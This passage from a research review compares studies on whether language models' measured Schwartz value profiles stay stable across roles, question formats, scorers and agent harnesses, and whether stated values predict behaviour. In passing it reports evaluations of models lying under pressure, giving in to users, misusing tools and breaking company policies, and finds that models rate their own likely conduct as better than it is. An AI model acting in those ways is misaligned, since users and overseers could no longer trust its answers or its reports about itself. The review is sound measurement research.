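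Didenko and colleagues calculated W for their twenty models on two axes, one from obedient to emancipative values and the other from sacred to secular values. They also gave eleven of the models the survey in Russian and at a second temperature.

| What changed | W, emancipative axis | W, secular axis | Average W by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role (4) | 0.740 | 0.510 | 0.25 |
| Topic (7) | 0.651 | 0.497 | 0.14 |
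| Language (2) | 0.951 | 0.895 | 0.50 |
| Temperature (2) | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.50 |

All eight figures are clearly above chance, but the two for roles reflect different levels of agreement. A W of 0.740 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.65 between roles, while a W of 0.510 corresponds to only 0.35. Part of the shortfall from perfect agreement is unavoidable because each role has its own scenarios, so even perfectly stable models would have reached average correlations of only about 0.80 and 0.56.

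The scores themselves varied much more. The average share of emancipative or secular choices was 0.573 when the model acted as an agent and 0.797 when it judged somebody else's behaviour. By topic, it ranged from 0.549 for science to 0.756 for family. A single published score therefore depends heavily on the mix of roles and topics in the survey.

The models' ranking was stable mainly at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, but T-lite moved from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis. Roles also affected some models' scores more than others. DeepSeek v3.2's emancipative score varied by 0.071 between roles and GigaChat 2 Max's by 0.461, so an average across roles describes DeepSeek fairly well but GigaChat badly.

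The survey always listed the options in the same order, which weakens the evidence for stable rankings. The emancipative or secular option came second in 92% of the items whose direction a word-based check could identify, so a model that tended to choose the second option would score high in every role, topic and language. A small pilot found no substantial effect of order, but the records do not give its size. Reversing the options in half the runs would show whether order affects the rankings.

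Generalisability theory explains how rankings can be reliable when scores are not. A change that raises every model's score by 0.2 leaves the ranking the same, so it counts as error only when the score itself matters, for instance if a company accepts only models above a certain threshold. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* therefore recommends separate reliability coefficients for rankings and for scores.

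A stable ranking of models on one value is also different from a stable ranking of values within one model. Didenko and colleagues tested only the ranking of models. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) tested something closer to a ranking within each model, but of outcomes rather than values. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to them, such as shutdown or losing their memory between conversations, in five question formats with five repeats each. Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis.

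Only 12.4% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's was common to all formats, and the other 87.6% depended on the format. When Hung ran the same analysis on artificial data with no effect of format, the share that depended on the format exceeded 36.5% only one time in twenty. The reliability coefficient for a model's order of preferences was 0.348, and reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. These outcomes are unusual things to ask a model about, so ordinary values may be more stable, but the result is a reason not to treat the order of values in one survey as settled.

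### Profiles as distributions

Zhang and colleagues describe each model by the distribution of its 625 ten-value vectors instead of a single average. An average can hide large differences in spread. Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.2 3B are at similar distances from the average human profile (0.608 and 0.684), but the spread of their vectors is 0.480 for Claude and 0.067 for Llama.

To compare models with human groups, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move, and how much it must change shape, to become another. For two normal distributions of a single value, its square is

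$$W_2^2 = (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2.$$

Suppose a model's scores for a value have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and a human group's scores have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The squared distance is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, and 90% of it comes from the difference between the means.

The real data gave a similar result. About 92% of the squared distance between models and human groups came from the difference in means. The simple average that Zhang and colleagues criticise would therefore have given nearly the same answer about how far models are from people. The spread also shows that 11 of the 21 models in their main table varied less than any national group. But a national group's spread measures how much people differ from one another, while a model's spread measures how much its vectors change with context.

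These distributions also leave out some of the variation discussed in this section, because each vector already averages all the items on a value. If a model gave the same firm, opposite answers to Dir-1 and Dir-2 in all 625 contexts, its self-direction score would be 0.50 every time, and it would look moderate. Didenko and colleagues mention a real case of this kind from their earlier research, in which YandexGPT and GigaChat chose the individualist option in some scenarios and the collectivist one in others.

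The mean may be enough to rank models on one value, provided that they all answer the same items and the gaps between them are larger than the error calculated over items. It is less suited to predicting single answers. The following table shows how many of the worked example's answers a researcher would guess correctly, either by assuming that the model always supports a value whose share is at least one half, or by using the majority answer to each item.

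| Value | Guessing from the value's share | Guessing from each item's majority |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 64% | 80% |
| Benevolence | 80% | 80% |
| Self-direction | 50% | 100% |

For benevolence, the share predicts the model's answers as well as the separate items do, because the model treats all the items alike. For self-direction, only the separate items predict its answers, and they do so perfectly. Neither would predict which answer the model would give to a new self-direction item, though the pattern so far suggests that it would give the same one in every run.

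## Whether profiles agree across question formats and with behaviour

A researcher may have labels for the same model from ratings, forced choices and free text. Merging them into one profile assumes that the formats measure the same thing. More labels usually give a steadier average, but if a model rates security highly and rarely chooses it over other values, an average of the two results doesn't describe its answers in either format.

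Merging also gives the formats arbitrary weights. Chetvergov and colleagues asked each model 10,600 rating questions, 12,160 choice questions and 5,144 free-text questions. Pooling the answers would give choices 44% of the weight and free text 18%, just because the choice format takes more questions.

### The same situations in different formats

For *STONIC*, Chetvergov and colleagues took 5,144 situations from four existing collections, or banks: 3,000 dilemmas for AI systems, 1,360 everyday dilemmas, 680 short moral choices and 104 situations from Value Portrait. Each situation comes with two prewritten responses, or five in Value Portrait. The researchers used each situation in three formats:

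- **Rating:** the model sees one response at a time and rates how similar it is to its own thoughts.
- **Choice:** the model picks one of two responses, then answers again with the options swapped.
- **Free answer:** the model writes what should be done and why, without seeing the responses.

The study covered 35 configurations, each an open-weight model with fixed settings. Twenty were chat models and fifteen were base models, which have had no training as assistants. The newest included Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, but the study tested no closed models such as GPT or Claude.

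One test needs no value labels. A pair of responses scores $s = 1$ if the model chooses the response it rated higher, 0 if it chooses the other one, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. The effect is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b=1}^{4}\left(\bar{s}_b - 0.5\right),$$

where $\bar{s}_b$ is the average score in bank $b$. This is a macro-average, so the bank with 3,000 situations counts no more than the one with 104.

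Only 17 of the 35 configurations gave enough usable answers. Most of the others were base models that did not follow the answer format. All 17 tended to choose the response they had rated higher, in every bank, and ten met all the researchers' conditions for claiming that ratings predict choices. The median effect for these ten was 0.228, which means that choices matched ratings in about 73% of pairs. Qwen3.6 27B had the highest agreement, at 86%.

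The agreement between value profiles was less even. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.43 between ratings and free answers, and 0.50 between choices and free answers. The researchers also gave the models the PVQ-40, and its profiles were almost unrelated to those from free answers, with a median correlation of 0.04. The average profiles put different values first:

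| Format | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 | Self-direction | Universalism | Power |
| Ratings of responses | Conformity | Benevolence | Achievement |
| Choices | Self-direction | Conformity | Power |
| Free answers | Benevolence | Security | Power |

Part of the 0.73 comes from the method. The rating and choice profiles both use the value labels of the same prewritten responses, so any labelling error affects both in the same way. Free answers are new texts and are labelled separately.

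A model's answers can also differ between formats within a single situation. GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network, but picked a different response whenever it had to choose. In its free answer, it recommended consulting a divorce attorney.

Later, each model had to choose between its own free answer and the prewritten responses. On a scale from −1 (always the prewritten response) to +1 (always its own), the median was 0.79 for the 17 configurations that met the conditions, and all 17 chose their own answers more often. Their choices were thus consistent with what they had written, but this may have little to do with values, since a model might choose its own answer for its style or level of detail.

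### What failing the coverage rule means

Chetvergov and colleagues also tested the stronger claim that a model expresses the same values in the same situation whatever the format. They checked whether a situation's ten-value profiles in two formats were more alike than profiles of randomly paired situations from the same bank. For ratings and free answers, the same-situation profiles were more alike in all 18 configurations where the comparison was possible, but the median difference in cosine similarity was only 0.070.

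To count as evidence of a shared profile, a result had to meet four conditions:

- At least 80% of the items in every bank, and at least 80 items in each, give usable data.
- The average effect is positive and statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.
- The effect is positive in at least three of the four banks.
- The average stays positive when any one bank is left out.

No configuration met the coverage condition, mainly because ValueLlama, the main program used to label the text, found no value in nearly half of the free answers, and the researchers treated those answers as missing. AVIBE, for example, gave a valid free answer to every question, but only 68% of its answers received a value label. The highest share for any configuration was 78%, so none could have passed, however similar its profiles were.

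This failure means that the data cannot establish a shared profile, but it does not prove that the profiles differ. The rule is still sensible, because when a scorer labels only the clearest answers, the answers left to compare do not represent the whole survey.

The choice of scorer matters a lot. The researchers ran five versions of the scorer on the free answers and compared three of them with the majority labels of three human annotators. The last column gives the F1 score, which is 1 when the scorer's values match the majority labels exactly and falls when it misses values or adds extra ones.

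| Scorer | Answers with at least one value | Same top value as DeBERTa on sentences | F1 against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueLlama on extracted passages | 53% | 31% | 0.33 |
| DeBERTa on extracted passages | 96% | 59% | 0.63 |
| DeBERTa on sentences | 97% | – | – |
| DeBERTa on the whole answer | 97% | 82% | – |
| FULCRA on the whole answer | 97% | 32% | 0.81 |

ValueLlama's labels agreed least with the human annotations, although the comparison is a little unfair because it covers only whether a value is present, while ValueLlama also labels whether the text supports or opposes that value. FULCRA's labels agreed most, but on only 91 of the 200 annotated answers. FULCRA also found several values in 96% of all free answers, with the top two almost tied, so it is a poor basis for ranking values. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another (Fleiss' kappa = 0.415).

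The researchers also ranked the models by overall consistency. Swapping the scorer barely changed this ranking, with correlations of at least 0.966. These correlations don't validate the labels, because every version of the ranking includes the same rating and choice data.

### Questionnaires and everyday replies

Song and colleagues compared questionnaire profiles with the probabilities that models gave to prewritten replies from Value Portrait, a measure closer to ordinary use. They tested eight open models, two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS.

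The 40-item and 21-item versions of the PVQ ranked the ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. The reply probabilities matched the questionnaires less closely, with correlations of 0.31 for the 40-item version and 0.28 for the 21-item version. On the 40-item version, the correlation for individual models ranged from 0.72 for Qwen2.5-72B to −0.08 for Qwen3-30B.

The researchers then asked how much of the variation in item scores the value labels explain. If a model has a stable preference for security, its scores for different security items should be similar.

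| Scores | Variation explained by value labels | Expected with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Models' ratings on the PVQ-40 | 53% | 23% |
| Models' probabilities for the replies | 4% | 4% |
| People's ratings of the same replies | 8% | 2% |

Items on the same value no longer look similar in the reply probabilities. The reply labels do contain some information, because they explain more of people's ratings than shuffled labels do (last row). But they explain only 8% of even people's ratings, so the models' 4% should be compared with that rather than with the PVQ-40's 53%.

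#### Why the questionnaires look consistent

A likely explanation is that models can tell from a questionnaire's wording which value it measures. When Song and colleagues asked models whether an item measured a given value or trait, their average F1 score was between 0.69 and 0.83 on four established questionnaires and 0.09 on the prewritten replies. A model can recognise that several items are about helping others and answer them alike without having the same tendency in conversation.

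To test this, the researchers rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious. On a personality questionnaire, the share of variation explained by the labels fell from 49% to 24%, with decreases in all eight models. On the PVQ-40, it fell only from 53% to 43%, with decreases in five models, so the evidence is weaker for values than for personality.

A similar contrast appeared when the researchers told seven of the models to answer as, for example, an old person or a left-wing person. They compared the resulting changes with differences between real groups in the European Social Survey. The changes in PVQ-40 answers resembled the real differences, with an average cosine similarity of 0.60, but the changes in reply probabilities did not, with an average of −0.03.

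#### The human comparison and the limits of log-probabilities

The gap would mean little if the PVQ and the replies were unrelated. To check, Song and colleagues derived the replies' value labels from four fifths of the human participants and tested them on the rest. People rated replies higher when the replies' values matched their own questionnaire profiles, so PVQ answers and reply ratings are related in people.

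However, the people rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts, which is another kind of self-report, and nobody measured how likely they were to write such replies. The human comparison therefore shows that people's stated values agree across two sets of materials. The test for models was harder because it compared stated values with text probabilities.

Log-probabilities are also an imperfect measure of behaviour because they depend on a reply's wording, style and length as well as its values. Scoring replies by their average log-probability per token changes some of the correlations, but the questionnaires still agree with each other significantly more than with the reply probabilities. The method covers only prewritten replies, which the model might never produce. When the researchers ranked the five prewritten replies to each query together with ten that the model had written,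 the highest-ranked prewritten reply typically came fourth, so the prewritten replies were plausible but not what the model was most likely to write. The method also requires token probabilities, which many closed models do not provide.

### Stated values and concrete dilemmas

Other studies use dilemmas, which also work with closed models. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared PVQ-40 profiles with answers to 1,440 questions that set opposing Schwartz values against each other. The ten models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 6 for each value, and the researchers centred both profiles before comparing them.

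| Value | Average change from the PVQ-40 to the dilemmas | Models that moved in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

The shared direction suggests that the format changes the profile systematically. It might then be possible to correct for the format, but the correction would depend on which dilemmas were used. For example, tradition may have risen because the researchers wrote scenarios involving tradition, which an answer then has to discuss.

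#### Choosing among actions

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, built the VALACT-15K dataset from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 wrote two actions for each of the ten values in every scenario, and the researchers divided these into 15,000 four-option questions. They tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, along with 47 Americans.

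In the profile from the choices, each value's score is the share of questions in which the model chose that value's action, minus the 10% expected from random choice. The stated profile is the centred PVQ-40. The two profiles correlated at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. With only ten values, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so both figures are consistent with anything from no relation to a fairly strong one, and the difference between them means little.

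The ten models' choice profiles were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair, while correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of the human variation is noise, because each person answered only about 110 questions and each model answered thousands. Because the models' choices differ so little, the study can hardly test whether differences in their questionnaire profiles predict differences in their choices.

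#### Giving advice in conversation

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) studied the advice models write. They collected 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for guidance. For each scenario, the model first stated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of the ten values. In separate tasks, it wrote a reply directly ("fast") or after four steps of written reasoning ("slow").

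Two versions of GPT-4.1 labelled the values in each text, with a kappa of about 0.62 against human labels. For the reasoning, the researchers combined the labels from the four steps by plurality, and in a tie they took the most recent one. They then compared the stated values with those in the reply, using macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. These are the results for 500 scenarios:

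| Model | Fast reply | Slow reply | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Agreement was better than chance in all four models but far from perfect. Reasoning reduced it in three of them and slightly raised it in Gemini.

The scoring may make the gap look larger than it is, because the researchers counted any value that a reply did not mention as neutral. If a model lists five values that advice should encourage and then writes a short reply about two of them, that counts as three mismatches, even though the reply contradicts none of the five. GPT-4o's fast replies differed from its stated values by an average of about 3.4 steps over the ten values, where moving from "encourage" to "neutral", for example, is one step. Some of these steps are probably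 omissions rather than conflicts.

Most of these tests also use hypothetical situations. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) criticises an earlier comparison of stated and revealed preferences because the model had no reason to think it was making an actual choice. The same objection applies to the dilemmas above, but less to written advice, since models really do give advice.

### Agents and their software

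Agents carry out tasks with tools, so their behaviour includes actions as well as text. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) created 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments. Each task brings two values into conflict without naming them. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5.

A language model scored the agent's sequence of actions on a list of criteria for each value, giving each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points. The score for value $v$ in one task is

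$$A_v = R \times \frac{\sum_k w_k y_k}{2\sum_k w_k},$$

where $y_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$, $w_k$ is its weight and $R$ sets the scale. Suppose that $R$ is 10 and that three criteria with weights 2, 1 and 1 receive 2, 1 and 0 points. The score is then 10 × 5/8, or 6.25. The researchers averaged these scores over tasks and also fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to show which value won when two conflicted.

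Among the Schwartz values, security (6.93), self-direction (6.80) and universalism (6.49) scored highest on average. Benevolence (5.23) was among the lowest, although it was among the top values in Huang and colleagues' PVQ-40 profiles. The two studies used different models, but Dong and colleagues also gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and the models' priorities differed between the two formats.

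They then changed the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. They tested three models in four harnesses, covering 93 combinations of model and value. Across harnesses, the score varied by more than one point in 74% of these combinations and by more than two points in 26%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, conformity ranked seventh in a basic harness and second in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent system. Some of this variation may be noise, because the full benchmark averages only about 26 tasks for each of its 332 values.

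Profiles based on behaviour also vary with the type of task. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compares the profiles of nine models when they give advice, describe what they would do themselves, or carry out tasks. Within a setting, two random halves of the data gave almost the same profile, with an average correlation of 0.93. Across settings, correlations averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.37 to 0.97, so no single questionnaire profile could match all of these behavioural profiles perfectly.

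### Predicting a particular model's behaviour

Even a good match between stated values and behaviour may not reveal anything about the particular model. If most assistants prefer honesty to flattery, a model can predict its own behaviour by describing a typical assistant. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested for this in nine models, using nine behavioural evaluations that covered problems such as lying under pressure, giving in to users and misusing tools. It ran three of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with and without reasoning.

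Each evaluation has many conditions. In the test of whether the model gives in to users, for example, the conditions are academic subjects. The researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when the user objected. They then checked how well different predictions matched the variation between conditions.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
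|---|---|
| The model describes its own behaviour | 0.04 |
| The same, with the situation framed as a conflict between its stated values | 0.09 |
| The model sees the exact test questions and predicts its own behaviour | 0.24 |
| The model sees the exact questions and predicts the behaviour of AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models see the exact questions and predict their own behaviour | 0.35 |
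| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The second row is the closest to using a value profile, and its correlation is very weak. More information improved the predictions, but a model predicted its own behaviour no better than that of a generic agent. The three frontier models did no better at this than the smaller ones. Models also tended to predict better behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, with predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower.

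A low correlation between self-descriptions and behaviour could mean that models behave alike, which leaves few differences for their self-descriptions to predict. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the measurable variation was specific to each model. This share was only about 4% for a test of ability but about 97% for two tests of whether agents break company policies. Yet even in the policy tests, self-descriptions correlated with behaviour at only 0.01 and 0.08.

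These results concern specific behaviours rather than Schwartz values, and they test whether a model can predict the situations in which it will behave badly. A profile might still predict the model's average behaviour. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone rankings also show that past choices can predict new choices in the same format.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared models' past choices with their stated reasons. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B chose between two options that differed on four attributes, such as the safety and effectiveness of a drug, and named the attribute that mattered most. A weighted sum of the attributes, with weights fitted to each model's earlier choices, predicted 80% of its new choices. But the attribute the model named matched the one with the most influence in the weighted sum only 61% of the time.

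### Evidence from training on surveys

The best evidence that survey answers and behaviour are connected comes from training models to change their answers. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models, Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on survey ratings alone. For each value, they trained a version of each model to give the lowest rating to statements about that value and keep its original ratings for all other values. The original rating of a statement was the model's majority answer across several wordings of the question. They also trained a control version in the same way, but with no ratings changed.

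The training carried over to new survey statements, where ratings of the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on a six-point scale. The researchers then tested the models on Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had marked which verdict someone less committed to the value would give. In a post about refusing to lend a friend money, for example, less concern for security should make "you were wrong" more likely.

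They measured the change in the probabilities of the three possible verdicts as

$$G = \Delta P_{\text{low}} - \Delta P_{\text{high}} + 0.5\,\Delta P_{\text{other}},$$

where "low" is the verdict expected from a weaker commitment, "high" is the one expected from a stronger commitment, and "other" is the remaining verdict. Moving 10 percentage points from "high" to "low" gives a gain of 20%, because the move counts once as a loss and once as a gain. The average gain was 5.1% for Falcon, 10.6% for Llama and 18.5% for Qwen. Even Qwen's result is therefore equivalent to moving only about 9 percentage points from one verdict to the opposite one.

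Self-direction, achievement, security, benevolence and universalism shifted in the expected direction in all three models. Conformity did not, although its survey ratings had fallen. Most of the conformity statements were about following rules or holding back. After Nie and colleagues rewrote them to describe actions, the average gain became positive in every model. The effect on behaviour therefore depends on both the value and its wording in the survey.

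Three of the models also played text-based adventure games. Lowering achievement reduced all three models' scores, as expected in games that reward reaching goals. Lowering power raised Qwen's score and reduced the other two.

These experiments show that training on survey answers can change behaviour in other formats. They do not show that an untrained model's survey profile predicts its behaviour, because the training may have created the connection. Ordinary training can also change survey answers and behaviour differently. Song and colleagues compared four base models with their chat versions on three values or traits that reflect concern for others. Questionnaire scores rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but the corresponding reply probabilities rose in seven and fell in five.
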